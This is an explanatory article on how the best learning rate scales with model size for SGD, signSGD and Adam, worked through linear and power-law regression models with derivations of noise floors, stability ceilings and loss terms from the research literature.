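# How the best learning rate changes with model size for SGD, signSGD and Adam

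## The update rules, the learning rate and model size

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training measures how wrong the network's outputs are, changes every weight a little to make the outputs less wrong, and repeats this thousands of times. An optimizer is the rule for calculating the changes from the measurement. Nearly every optimizer has a learning rate, a number that scales the changes. If the learning rate is too small, training wastes computing time, and if it is too large, training breaks down.

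The best learning rate depends on model size. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) gives a typical example in which a learning rate that suits a network with 512 hidden units can make a network with 2,048 units diverge or train much more slowly. This is a problem for developers, who like to tune settings on small models, where trial runs take less compute, and reuse them on large ones. The correction for size also depends on the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while signSGD uses only the gradient's sign, and the two need different corrections. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, behaves roughly like signSGD.

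The loss is a number that measures the model's error. In regression it is the squared difference between prediction and target, and in a language model it is high when the model gave little probability to the word that came next. The list of all the weights is θ, and d is the number of weights. The gradient is a list of d numbers, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Computing the gradient over all the data would be slow, so at each step the optimizer draws a random batch of B examples and averages their gradients. This average, g, equals the full gradient in expectation, and its variance falls as 1/B.

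Model size is commonly measured by the width n or the number of parameters d. The width is the number of units in a hidden layer. A weight matrix between two hidden layers of width n has n² entries, so d grows roughly as n² when the number of layers is fixed. Simple regression models have no layers, so their size is measured by d (written M in some settings).

### The three update rules

SGD subtracts a multiple of the gradient at each step t:

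θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate. SignSGD replaces every entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative (an entry of exactly zero stays zero):

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η sign(gₜ)

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

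All the operations act on each weight separately. The decay settings β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages discount old gradients. Kingma and Ba's defaults are 0.9 and 0.999, so m covers roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, which biases them towards zero early on. To correct for this, Adam divides mₜ by 1 − β₁ᵗ to get m̂ₜ, and vₜ by 1 − β₂ᵗ to get v̂ₜ. The constant ε, by default 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. The default learning rate is 0.001.

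Now switch the averages off by setting β₁ = β₂ = 0. Then mₜ is just gₜ and vₜ is just gₜ², and both corrections divide by 1. If ε is negligible, the update becomes

η gₜ / √(gₜ²) = η gₜ / |gₜ| = η sign(gₜ)

which is signSGD. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, write out the same algebra for RMSprop, a forerunner of Adam that has only the average of squares. The default settings are a long way from zero, of course, so how closely signSGD's results carry over to Adam in real use is a matter for experiment.

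### How long a step is

The length of an SGD step is η times the length of the gradient. As training approaches a solution, the gradient shrinks, so the steps shrink even when η is fixed.

SignSGD has no such brake. Each of the d weights moves by exactly η, so by Pythagoras the step has length

√(η² + η² + … + η²) = η√d

whatever the gradient is, provided none of its entries is exactly zero. With η = 0.001, a model with a million weights takes steps of length 1, and a model with a billion weights takes steps of length 31.6. Adam shares much of this behaviour. Kingma and Ba point out that multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves Adam's update unchanged, because the constant cancels between m̂ and √v̂, and that η roughly bounds the movement of each weight. Adam's steps do get shorter when recent gradients disagree in sign, which signSGD's cannot.

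The documentation of Optax, a software library of optimizers, runs signSGD on the function x₁² + x₂² + x₃², starting from the point (1, 2, 3) with η = 0.003. The loss starts at 14.0 and is still 13.8 after five steps. Gradient descent (SGD with an exact gradient) would reach 13.2 in the same five steps, because the gradient at the start, (2, 4, 6), is large. Gradient descent multiplies each weight by 0.994 at every step, so after 2,000 steps its loss is below one billionth and still falling. By then signSGD has brought every weight to within 0.003 of zero, but its steps stay at 0.003, so a weight at 0.001 jumps to −0.002, then back to 0.001, and so on for as long as training continues.

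The role of model size shows up in a bound from Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*. Suppose the loss curves upwards along weight i at a rate of at most lᵢ. Then one signSGD step with an exact gradient leaves a loss of at most

old loss − η ‖g‖₁ + (η²/2)(l₁ + l₂ + … + l_d)

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The middle term is progress. The last term is the cost of overshooting, and every weight in the model adds to it, however small that weight's gradient. The matching bound for gradient descent, with λ for the largest curvature in any direction, is

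old loss − η ‖g‖² + (η²/2) λ ‖g‖²

For SGD, the first-order decrease in the loss and the second-order increase both scale with the squared length of the gradient, so the limit on η doesn't depend on the gradient. Any η below 2/λ lowers the loss at any point in training. For signSGD the condition is η < 2‖g‖₁ / (l₁ + … + l_d), and this limit falls as the gradient shrinks.

In the Optax example every curvature is 2. The signSGD learning rate that lowers the loss most in one step is η = 2 at the starting point (1, 2, 3) and η = 0.02 at (0.01, 0.02, 0.03). For gradient descent it is η = 0.5 at both points. If the function is extended to d weights, each at the same distance δ from its target, the loss is dδ² and the best signSGD learning rate is δ, which equals √(loss/d). With a hundred times as many weights and the same loss, the best signSGD learning rate is therefore ten times smaller, while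 the best learning rate for gradient descent is still 0.5.

That calculation leaves out batch noise, which matters a great deal in practice and changes how the best learning rate depends on size for both optimizers. In *Exact risk curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions*, Xiao, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analyze noisy linear regression and shrink the learning rate as 1/d. They need this scaling to keep progress and noise in balance as the problem grows.

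### The learning-rate ceiling and the optimal learning rate

The learning-rate ceiling is the largest learning rate at which training stays stable, meaning the loss does not diverge. The optimal, or best, learning rate is the one that gives the lowest loss at the end of training.

Each step of gradient descent on the three-weight function multiplies every weight by 1 − 2η. The weights shrink if η is below 1, so the ceiling on stable learning rates is 1. The optimum is half that, because at η = 0.5 the multiplier is zero and a single step takes every weight to zero. The gap is small here because there is no noise. With noise, a stable learning rate can still leave the loss far higher than a smaller one would.

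Practitioners encounter both quantities when they run a sweep, training the same model at a range of learning rates and comparing the results. Google's guide to tuning neural networks says that any training run becomes unstable if the learning rate is too large, but that this is a problem only when it forces the user to choose a rate that is too low. The largest stable rate can also change. In one of the guide's examples, high learning rates no longer trained well after a change to the network. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, known as warmup, made training stable again at rates up to 0.1.

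Theoretical results need the same care, because a formula for the largest stable learning rate is often easier to derive than one for the best learning rate. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) analyses SGD on a solvable regression problem and finds that the two are the same in three of its four regimes. In *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, Kim, Song and Yun (2026) study signSGD on the same kind of problem and find that extra computing power brings essentially no improvement in the loss at the largest stable learning rate. They therefore work with the best learning rate instead.

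### What a scaling exponent is

Most results about learning rates and model size take the form of a power law. In the notation of Kim and colleagues, the learning rate for a model of size M is

η = M^(−e)

up to a constant factor. The number e is the scaling exponent. The constant depends on details such as the data and the units of the loss, and theory seldom predicts it. A developer can measure it on a small model, however, and the exponent then gives the learning rate for a large one.

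Suppose the best learning rate for a network with 512 hidden units is 0.001, and the network grows to 2,048 units, a factor of 4. If the best learning rate falls as the square root of width (an exponent of 1/2), it should drop by a factor of √4 = 2, to 0.0005. If the exponent is 1, it should drop by a factor of 4, to 0.00025. If the exponent is 0, it should not change. The learning rates for exponents of 1/2 and 1 differ by only a factor of 2 here, which a sweep could easily correct, but they would differ by a factor of 8 if the width grew 64-fold.

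Exponents can also differ between parts of one network. According to *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), common assumptions imply a learning rate proportional to 1/√n for the hidden layers and to 1/n for the final (readout) layer, which turns internal activity into predictions. A single learning rate cannot follow both rules, so the maximal update parameterization (muP) gives each kind of layer its own initialization and learning rate.

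To measure an exponent, a researcher finds the best learning rate at several sizes and plots it against size on logarithmic axes. A power law appears as a straight line with slope −e. The exponent depends on how size is measured. Because d grows roughly as n², a learning rate that falls as n to the power −1/2 falls only as d to the power −1/4. A regression exponent in terms of d therefore can't be compared directly with a neural-network exponent in terms of n.

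### Where signSGD came from

SignSGD entered machine learning in its current form as a way to save bandwidth when many machines train one model together. In this setup, each worker computes a gradient on its own share of the data and sends it to a central server, which combines the gradients and sends back the result. With 32-bit numbers, this takes 64 bits per weight, per worker, at every step. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, proposed that each worker send only the signs of its gradient. The server then takes a majority vote for each weight and returns the winning sign, which cuts the traffic to 2 bits per weight, per worker.

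The idea of using gradient signs was older. Rprop, an algorithm from 1993, used them for fast and robust training, and by 2014 engineers had shown that one-bit gradients could work in distributed training of speech models. Bernstein and colleagues added a theory of when signSGD converges. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, a version of signSGD with a running average of the gradient matched Adam's accuracy and speed. They also pointed out that Adam becomes signSGD when its averages keep only the current gradient.

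That last observation accounts for most of the theoretical interest today. Adam and its variants dominate the training of large language models, but their interacting averages make them hard to analyse, and much of the theory on how loss improves with scale has dealt with SGD instead. SignSGD is easier to analyse than Adam and resembles it more closely than SGD does. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, use signSGD as a proxy for Adam because it keeps what they regard as Adam's main property, updates of uniform size across weights. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) makes the same substitution to derive learning rates for LoRA, which adapts a trained model by adding small matrices to its weights.

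Researchers also use signSGD to study newer optimizers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*, treat the sign operation as a common mechanism behind several of them, including Lion, which applies it to each weight, and Muon, which applies a matrix version of it to a whole layer. In *Phases of Muon*, Paquette, Marshall and colleagues (2026) ask when Muon beats Adam, using signSGD in place of Adam so that they can calculate the answer.

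## Linear regression with equal input variances: SGD diverges, signSGD stalls

Linear regression is the simplest model in which the effect of size can be worked out by hand. The model has d inputs and d weights, and predicts the weighted sum θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d. Suppose the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one, and the target is a weighted sum of the same inputs with unknown true weights θ*. There is no label noise, so the true weights predict every target perfectly. At each step the optimizer receives one new example (batch size B = 1).

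Write δ = θ − θ* for the list of errors in the weights. The prediction error on one example is x·δ, the sum of the products xᵢδᵢ. The loss on that example is ½(x·δ)², and its gradient for weight i is (x·δ)xᵢ. Averaged over all possible examples, the loss is

R = ½(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) = ½‖δ‖²

This average is called the risk, and it is zero only when every weight is correct.

The gradient from a single example is noisy even though the targets are not. The exact gradient for weight i is δᵢ, but a single example's gradient for that weight has a typical size of ‖δ‖. If the errors are all about equally large, ‖δ‖ is about √d times |δᵢ|, so with 10,000 weights the noise in each entry is about a hundred times larger than the signal.

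### SGD: a ceiling of 2/(d + 2)

An SGD step changes δ into δ − η(x·δ)x. The squared length of the new error is

‖δ‖² − 2η(x·δ)² + η²(x·δ)²‖x‖²

The average of (x·δ)² is ‖δ‖². For the last term, split x into its component z along the direction of δ and its d − 1 components at right angles to it. All of them are independent standard Gaussians, and x·δ = z‖δ‖. The last term therefore needs the average of z²(z² + the other d − 1 squares). The fourth power of a standard Gaussian averages 3 and its square averages 1, which gives 3 + (d − 1) = d + 2. Hence

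average new R = R × [1 − 2η + (d + 2)η²]

The term 2η is the drift, the average progress towards the solution. The term (d + 2)η² is the update noise, the loss added by the random part of the step. Both are proportional to R, so their balance stays the same throughout training. The risk shrinks towards zero by a constant factor at every step if η is below 2/(d + 2), and grows exponentially if η is above that ceiling. The risk falls fastest at half the ceiling, η = 1/(d + 2), where each step removes a fraction 1/(d + 2) of it.

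*Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* (2026) expresses the same limit as 1/(d + 2), because its step size multiplies the gradient of the full squared error instead of half of it. The paper also shows that, among Gaussian inputs with a given largest variance, equal variances give the lowest limit. The result agrees with an older one from signal processing, where SGD on linear regression is called the least-mean-squares filter.

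The dependence on d comes entirely from batch noise. Gradient descent with exact gradients is stable here for any η below 2, regardless of the number of weights. According to *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014), SGD's largest stable η for any input distribution is at most 2 divided by the sum of the input variances, so at most 2/d here.

### SignSGD: a floor that grows as d²

The gradient (x·δ)xᵢ has the sign of x·δ times the sign of xᵢ, and signSGD moves weight i by η in the opposite direction. The squared length of the error becomes

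‖δ‖² − 2η sign(x·δ) [δ₁ sign(x₁) + … + δ_d sign(x_d)] + η²d

The middle term depends on how often x·δ and xᵢ have the same sign. They are two Gaussian numbers with correlation δᵢ/‖δ‖. For Gaussians with correlation ρ, the product of the signs averages (2/π) arcsin ρ, which is close to (2/π)ρ when ρ is small. The correlations are small as long as no single weight accounts for much of the total error. The bracketed sum, multiplied by sign(x·δ), then averages (2/π)‖δ‖, or (2/π)√(2R). Halving everything to get from ‖δ‖² to R gives

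average change in R per step = −(2√2/π) η√R + η²d/2

The sign of a weight's gradient gives very little information about which way to move it. With 1,000 equally wrong weights, each weight moves in the right direction on 51.0% of steps. With 10,000, it does so on 50.3%. SignSGD makes progress only because these small biases add up over all the weights and many steps.

Unlike SGD's, the two terms depend on R differently. The drift shrinks as √R, while the update noise stays at η²d/2 however small the risk becomes. When R is large the drift wins and the risk falls, so signSGD cannot diverge at any learning rate. When R is small the noise wins and the risk rises. They balance at the noise floor:

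R = π²η²d²/32 ≈ 0.31 (ηd)²

The following table compares the two optimizers at the same learning rates.

| Weights d | Learning rate η | SGD | signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | risk halves about every 690 steps | stalls at 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | risk grows tenfold about every 290 steps | stalls at 31 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | risk halves about every 6,900 steps | stalls at 0.31 |

Increasing d tenfold raises signSGD's risk floor a hundredfold, and cutting η tenfold brings it back to its original level. In the middle row, a signSGD run that starts at a risk of 0.5 is stable, but its risk ends at about sixty times its starting value.

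In the noise-free Optax example, signSGD kept every weight within one step of its target. Here a weight's typical error at the loss floor is π√d/4 steps, or about 25 steps when d = 1,000. Each weight takes a random walk with only a weak pull back towards its target.

To get below the floor, the learning rate has to fall during training. At a given risk R, the learning rate that lowers the risk most in one step is

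η = (2√2/π) √R/d ≈ 0.90 √R/d

Any rate below twice this value still makes some progress. Each time the risk falls by a factor of 100, signSGD's best rate falls by a factor of 10, while SGD's stays at 1/(d + 2). Even with the best rate at every step, signSGD reduces the risk by only (4/π²)R/d ≈ 0.41R/d per step, so it needs about 2.5 times as many steps as SGD.

However, the best learning rate at a given risk falls with size as 1/d for both optimizers, a scaling exponent of 1. Batch noise raises both exponents from their values with exact gradients, which were 0 for gradient descent and 1/2 for signSGD.

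As the Optax example showed, signSGD also stalls without any batch noise. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) simulates a five-layer network with a single weight per layer, trained on one example. The weights start equal and stay equal, so the model in effect has one adjustable number. With squared error, SGD diverges above its learning-rate ceiling, while signSGD runs with too high a learning rate "oscillate forever" instead of diverging. The simulations vary a constant that scales down the network's output, not the number of parameters, so they confirm the difference in behaviour but give no exponent for model size.

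In the simulations, SGD's divergence also depends on the loss function. With cross-entropy, the loss used to train classifiers and language models, SGD on the one-weight model has a range of learning rates at which it neither converges nor diverges. The gradient of squared error keeps growing as the prediction moves away from the target, but the gradient of cross-entropy levels off, so SGD takes steps of constant size when it is far from the solution, much as signSGD does.

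### The general equations and the four effects

Xiao and colleagues extended the signSGD calculation to correlated inputs, unequal variances and label noise. Let K be the covariance matrix of the inputs, D the diagonal matrix of their standard deviations, and ε the label noise. In a large model, one signSGD step changes the weights on average by

−η × φ(R)/√(2R) × D⁻¹K(θ − θ*)

where φ(R) is 2/π times the average of exp(−ε²/4R). The step also has a random part, whose covariance is η² times the covariance of the input signs. From these two pieces the authors build a stochastic differential equation, which describes a typical noisy training run in continuous time, and an ordinary differential equation for the risk, which gives a single smooth curve. Without label noise φ is 2/π, and with equal variances the curve follows the equation derived above.

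The equations also explain why the learning rate must be of order 1/d. Set η = c/d and measure time s in units of d steps. The equal-variance equation becomes

dR/ds = −(2√2/π) c√R + c²/2

and d has disappeared, so models of every size follow the same curve. If the learning rate shrank only as c/√d, the floor would be π²c²d/32 and would grow in proportion to the model. If it shrank faster than 1/d, the floor would vanish, but training would make almost no progress in d steps.

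Xiao and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian inputs and one new sample per step, the risk of signSGD approaches the smooth curve as d grows. Their bound on the gap is weak, shrinking more slowly than d^(−1/6), but in simulations the match is already close at d = 500. The proof also requires the eigenvalues of K (the input variances, when the inputs are uncorrelated) to stay above a fixed positive value as d grows. This excludes the power-law inputs that researchers use as a stand-in for large-model training.

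To compare signSGD with SGD, the authors separate its behaviour into four effects.

One effect is on the learning rate. SignSGD behaves roughly like SGD with a learning rate of (2/π)η/√(2P), where P is the risk including label noise. This effective rate is low when the loss is high and rises as the loss falls, which is the opposite of what a problem like this one needs. In the equal-variance case without label noise, it is the only effect that changes the average step, and it explains the stall because the rate keeps rising until the update noise cancels the progress.

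Label-noise compression multiplies the drift by a factor

ψ = average of exp(−ε²/4R) × √(1 + (variance of ε)/2R)

For Gaussian label noise, ψ is exactly 1. For noise with heavier tails it can be much larger, because most labels are then nearly correct and signSGD gives the few with very large errors no more weight than the rest. If the noise is always +1 or −1, ψ becomes very small once the model's own errors are small compared with 1. The sign of the prediction error then depends almost entirely on the noise and carries almost no information about the weights. At R = 0.05, for example, ψ is about 0.02 and signSGD practically stops. With equal input variances and the best learning rate for each optimizer, signSGD beats SGD only when ψ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. For many common noise distributions without heavy tails, such as the uniform and the exponential, ψ never exceeds about 2.5.

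The third effect, diagonal preconditioning, comes from the factor D⁻¹, which divides each weight's drift by the standard deviation of its input. This helps when the inputs are uncorrelated and have very different variances. It does nothing if a random rotation spreads the same variation evenly over all the inputs. In one four-input example, preconditioning makes the problem slightly harder.

Finally, taking signs changes the gradient noise. In SGD, weights on inputs with larger variance get larger noise, but in signSGD every weight gets noise of the same size. Xiao and colleagues say there is no short answer to how this affects training.

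### Tests on real data and the Cauchy case

Xiao and colleagues compared their equations with signSGD runs on four linear regression problems. Two used synthetic data with 500 inputs and 5,000 steps, one with Gaussian label noise and one with Cauchy noise. The third used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with targets of +1 for animals and −1 for vehicles. The fourth used IMDB film reviews. The predicted curves fit all four well.

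The two real datasets test the Gaussian assumption, because photographs and text are far from Gaussian. They do not test neural network training. The images first went through a fixed random layer, which left 400 inputs, and the reviews went through two such layers, which left 50. The review data also needed added noise, because the equations could not be solved numerically without it. The noise lowered classification accuracy by about two percentage points. The true weights and the label noise had to be estimated from a regression fit.

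The Cauchy run shows signSGD's main advantage. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. In 5,000 steps at the experiment's scale, about three labels would be off by more than 1,000. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.001, one such label would make SGD move a typical weight by a few tenths, while signSGD would still move it by 0.001. SGD does not converge on this problem, so the plot has no SGD curve. SignSGD converged as predicted.

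### How gradient noise affects speed and final loss

In *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how signSGD training depends on s, the standard deviation of random noise they add to the gradient. They don't assume a data model. The result applies to any smooth loss, and near a minimum they approximate the loss by a quadratic function.

With Gaussian noise, each weight's behaviour depends on the ratio of its true gradient g to s. If g is more than about 2.1 times s, the sign is almost always right and the weight moves at full speed, η per step. If g is less than about 1.4 times s, they approximate the average movement by

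−η √(2/π) g/s ≈ −0.80 η g/s

In this range, signSGD acts like SGD with its learning rate divided by the noise level. The formula is accurate only well inside the range. At the upper edge it gives 1.13η instead of the true value, 0.84η, and 1.13η is impossible because the step has size η. Between the two ranges, the paper gives bounds instead of a formula.

Doubling the noise halves signSGD's speed near the minimum and doubles its final loss, while for SGD it leaves the speed unchanged but quadruples the final loss. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues confirmed both scalings of the final loss in simulations on a quadratic function. Their equation for signSGD also tracked the loss in real training runs of four small neural networks, including a transformer trained on handwritten digits and a larger image network trained on CIFAR-10.

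The paper concludes that signSGD is more resilient to high noise. For Gaussian noise, this depends partly on how the learning rate is set. SGD with learning rate 0.80η/s moves at the same speed near the minimum as signSGD with learning rate η, and its final loss is about a third lower according to the paper's formulas. Taking signs therefore removes Gaussian noise no better than SGD does, but the user doesn't have to adjust the learning rate when the noise level changes.

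Heavy-tailed noise does give signSGD an advantage over SGD. When the noise has infinite variance (a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom), SGD diverges, while the constant in signSGD's drift falls only from 0.80 to 0.71. This agrees with what Xiao and colleagues saw with Cauchy label noise.

SignSGD's final loss is proportional to η in the theory with fixed gradient noise, but to η² in the regression without label noise, because the regression's gradient noise is proportional to √R and so shrinks as the model improves. Substituting s = √(2R) into the fixed-noise formula gives a final loss of 0.20 (ηd)², compared with the 0.31 (ηd)² derived above. The scaling is the same, but the constants differ because the regression's gradient noise is not Gaussian.

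For questions about model size, the regression theory is safer to rely on. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues take the learning rate to zero for a model of fixed size, and their error bound contains a constant that may grow with d. Xiao and colleagues point out that it is therefore unclear whether the approximation still holds when the model grows as the learning rate shrinks.

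## Power-law regression: the terms of the loss and the learning-rate ceiling

Equal input variances simplify the arithmetic, but they make SGD's loss shrink by a constant factor at every step, whereas a language model's loss falls slowly, as a power of the number of steps and of the model's size. Kim and colleagues start from a formula for the loss that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to language models in 2020, M^(−τ₁) + T^(−τ₂), where M is the number of parameters and T is the number of training steps. Linear regression behaves similarly if the inputs have very unequal variances. The standard version of this problem is the power-law random features model.

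### The power-law random features model

Each data point is a long list of v independent Gaussian inputs with mean zero. Input j has variance j^(−2α), where α is the feature decay. The hundredth input has variance 1/10,000 when α = 1 and 1/10 when α = 0.25. The target is a weighted sum of the inputs, where input j has weight j^(−β) and β is the target decay. There is no label noise.

Input j therefore contributes j^(−2α−2β) to the average squared target. All the results below assume that α + β is above 1/2, which keeps the sum of these contributions bounded as the number of inputs grows.

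A fixed random matrix, called the sketch, mixes the v inputs into M features, and the model learns one weight per feature. The sketch's entries are Gaussian with variance 1/M. Because M is smaller than v, the model cannot fit the target perfectly, however long it trains. A larger M gives the model more capacity without changing the data. The loss L is the average squared error, which is twice the risk R of the previous section.

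*4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* explains why this regression is a reasonable stand-in for training a large model. Developers of language models have so much text that they are limited by computing power, not data. The regression reproduces this by drawing a fresh example at every step. The compute it uses is the number of weights times the number of examples, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer examples.

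The model is still widely used, with variations. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) adds label noise and replaces the random sketch with a cut-off that keeps only the inputs with the largest variance. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) keeps the sketch but divides each SGD gradient by its length.

### The four terms of the SGD loss

In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Elliot Paquette and three co-authors derive the loss of SGD after T steps at a constant learning rate η:

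L ≈ M^(−2α + max(0, 1−2β)) + (Tη)^(−(2α+2β−1)/(2α)) + M^(−1) (Tη)^(−(2α−1)/(2α)) + η (Tη)^(−(4α−1)/(2α))

The sign ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. From left to right, the terms are the approximation error, the aligned drift, the distorted drift and the update noise.

The approximation error is the loss that remains after endless training. A model with M weights can capture roughly the first M inputs. Each later input j adds its full j^(−2α−2β) to the loss, and these contributions sum to about M^(1−2α−2β). The sketch also blurs the captured inputs, which leaves an error of about j^(−2β) M^(−2α) on each. The two sums are of the same order if β is below 1/2, but if β is above 1/2, the blurring error is larger and the total is about M^(−2α).

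The aligned drift is the loss that gradient descent has not yet removed. Over T steps, the loss along input j shrinks by a factor of roughly exp(−2Tη j^(−2α)), so SGD learns the inputs for which j^(2α) is below Tη, which are the first J = (Tη)^(1/(2α)). The remaining inputs contribute J^(1−2α−2β), the second term of the formula.

The sketch also causes the distorted drift, by spreading a small part of each leading input over many directions that SGD learns slowly. The aligned drift starts out larger, but if α and β are both above 1/2, the distorted drift overtakes it once Tη reaches about M^(α/β). The distorted drift then dominates until the loss falls to the approximation error, at Tη of about M^(2α). If α or β is below 1/2, the distorted drift never matters.

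The fourth term is the update noise that SGD has added and not yet removed. In a direction of curvature λ, each step adds about η²λ²L to the loss. When β is above 1/2, SGD adds most of this noise in roughly the first 1/η steps, while L is still large, for a total of about ηλ². Later steps remove the noise from the first J directions. The remaining directions hold η times the sum of j^(−4α) for j above J, which is about ηJ^(1−4α).

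The approximation error and the aligned drift correspond to the two terms of the language-model formula, which has no terms for the distorted drift or the update noise.

### How taking signs changes one step

In an ICLR 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues derive the same kind of formula for signSGD, starting from the average effect of one step.

Let e be the prediction error on one example and φᵢ the value of feature i. On average, SGD moves weight i by −η times the average of eφᵢ, which can be written cᵢ. SignSGD moves it by −η times the average of sign(e) sign(φᵢ). Both e and φᵢ are Gaussian, and their correlation is cᵢ/(σᵢ√L), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. The arcsine rule from the previous section gives

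average signSGD movement of weight i ≈ −η × (2/π) × cᵢ / (σᵢ√L)

On average, then, signSGD moves each weight as SGD would with its learning rate multiplied by 2/(πσᵢ√L).

Each feature is a random mixture of all the inputs, so its variance σᵢ² is about 1/M times the sum of the input variances. If α is above 1/2, this sum stays bounded as the number of inputs v grows, and σᵢ is about M^(−1/2). If α is below 1/2, the sum grows as v^(1−2α). The theory keeps v proportional to M in this case, so σᵢ is about M^(−α). Dividing by σᵢ multiplies the learning rate by M^min(α, 1/2). Because the sketch gives all the features similar standard deviations, the division does little to speed up the slow directions relative to the fast ones.

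Kim and colleagues use the term "drift normalization" for the change in the average movement. Its more important part is the division by √L, which raises the effective learning rate as the loss falls. This increase caused the stall when the input variances were equal. But it helps somewhat with power-law inputs, because the loss remaining late in training lies in low-curvature directions, which SGD learns more and more slowly.

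Kim and colleagues use the term "noise reshaping" for the change in the random part of the step. The square of SGD's random movement along weight i is about η²σᵢ²L, so it shrinks as the loss L falls, while signSGD's is always η².

The average change per step in rᵢ, the part of the loss that lies in direction i, shows both effects together:

SGD: −2ηλᵢ rᵢ + η²λᵢ² L

signSGD: −(4η/(π√L)) λ̄ᵢ rᵢ + (2η²/π) Vᵢ

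λᵢ is the curvature in direction i, λ̄ᵢ is the curvature after division by the standard deviations, and Vᵢ is a number that depends on the features but not on the weights. The loss appears in SGD's noise term and in signSGD's drift term. With equal variances and no sketch, summing the signSGD line over all directions gives −(4η/π)√L + η²M, which is the previous section's equation written in terms of L.

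### The four terms of the signSGD loss

Adding up these steps over a whole run gives the signSGD loss:

L ≈ M^(−2α + max(0, 1−2β)) + (M^min(α, 1/2) Tη)^(−2(2α+2β−1)/(2α−2β+1)) + M^(−(6α−1)/(2α+1)) (Tη)^(−2(2α−1)/(2α+1)) + η² M^(2−min(1, 2α))

The approximation error is the same as for SGD, because it depends only on what M weights can express.

The two drift terms fall faster with T than SGD's do. Suppose that a drift term for SGD falls as (Tη)^(−x), and that the same term for signSGD falls as T^(−p). The quantity that matters for signSGD is the sum of its effective learning rates, which is proportional to the sum of 1/√L over the steps. If L falls as T^(−p), this sum grows as T^(1+p/2). The loss then falls as T to the power −x(1 + p/2), so

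p = x(1 + p/2), which gives p = 2x/(2 − x)

This exponent is always larger than x. For example, the aligned drift has exponent 1/3 for SGD and 0.4 for signSGD when α = 0.75 and β = 0, and 0.7 for SGD and 1.08 for signSGD when α = 1 and β = 0.2. As x approaches 2, p grows without limit. When β is above α + 1/2, x is larger than 2 and the formula for the aligned drift no longer applies. The effective learning rate then rises so quickly that the aligned drift reaches zero after a finite number of steps, of order 1/(η M^min(α, 1/2)).

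The update noise sets signSGD's final loss. At the end of a long run, drift and noise balance in every direction, so rᵢ settles at η√L Vᵢ/(2λ̄ᵢ). Kim and colleagues add these up over all directions and find

L = (π/4) η (σ₁ + … + σ_M) √L + approximation error

If the approximation error is negligible, the noise floor is

L = (π²/16) η² (σ₁ + … + σ_M)²

With equal variances and no sketch, the standard deviations add up to the number of weights, which gives the floor from the previous section. With power-law inputs, each of the M standard deviations is about M^(−min(α, 1/2)), so they add up to about M^(1−min(α, 1/2)). Squaring this sum and multiplying by η² gives the noise term η²M^(2−min(1, 2α)), which does not depend on the number of steps.

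The formulas are easier to compare with numbers filled in. This table sets α = β = 1.

| Term | SGD | signSGD |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | M^(−2) | M^(−2) |
| Aligned drift | (Tη)^(−3/2) | M^(−3) (Tη)^(−6) |
| Distorted drift | M^(−1) (Tη)^(−1/2) | M^(−5/3) (Tη)^(−2/3) |
| Update noise | η (Tη)^(−3/2) | η² M |

Training four times as long cuts SGD's update noise by a factor of 8 and leaves signSGD's unchanged. Making the model four times as large at the same learning rate leaves SGD's noise unchanged and multiplies signSGD's by 4.

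The two optimizers also respond differently to the learning rate. Halving η cuts signSGD's noise by a factor of 4 but raises SGD's by a factor of about 1.4. A larger rate makes SGD add more noise early on but also remove it faster, and when α is above 1/2 the faster removal has the larger effect. When α is below 1/2, a smaller rate reduces SGD's noise. Lowering η reduces signSGD's noise at every α, so getting a lower final loss from signSGD at a constant learning rate requires lowering that rate as the model grows. A lower rate also slows the drift, and the next section covers the best compromise for a given compute budget.

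### The two learning-rate ceilings

SGD's ceiling comes from feedback. The noise that SGD adds at each step is proportional to the current loss, and this noise raises the loss at later steps, which causes more noise. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* writes this as

L(T) = F(T) + K(T−1) L(0) + K(T−2) L(1) + … + K(0) L(T−1)

where F is the loss that gradient descent without noise would have, and K(s) is the noise that one unit of loss still causes s steps later. The sum of all the K values is the total loss that one unit of loss goes on to cause. If the sum is below 1, the disturbances die out. If it is above 1, each one produces a larger one and training diverges.

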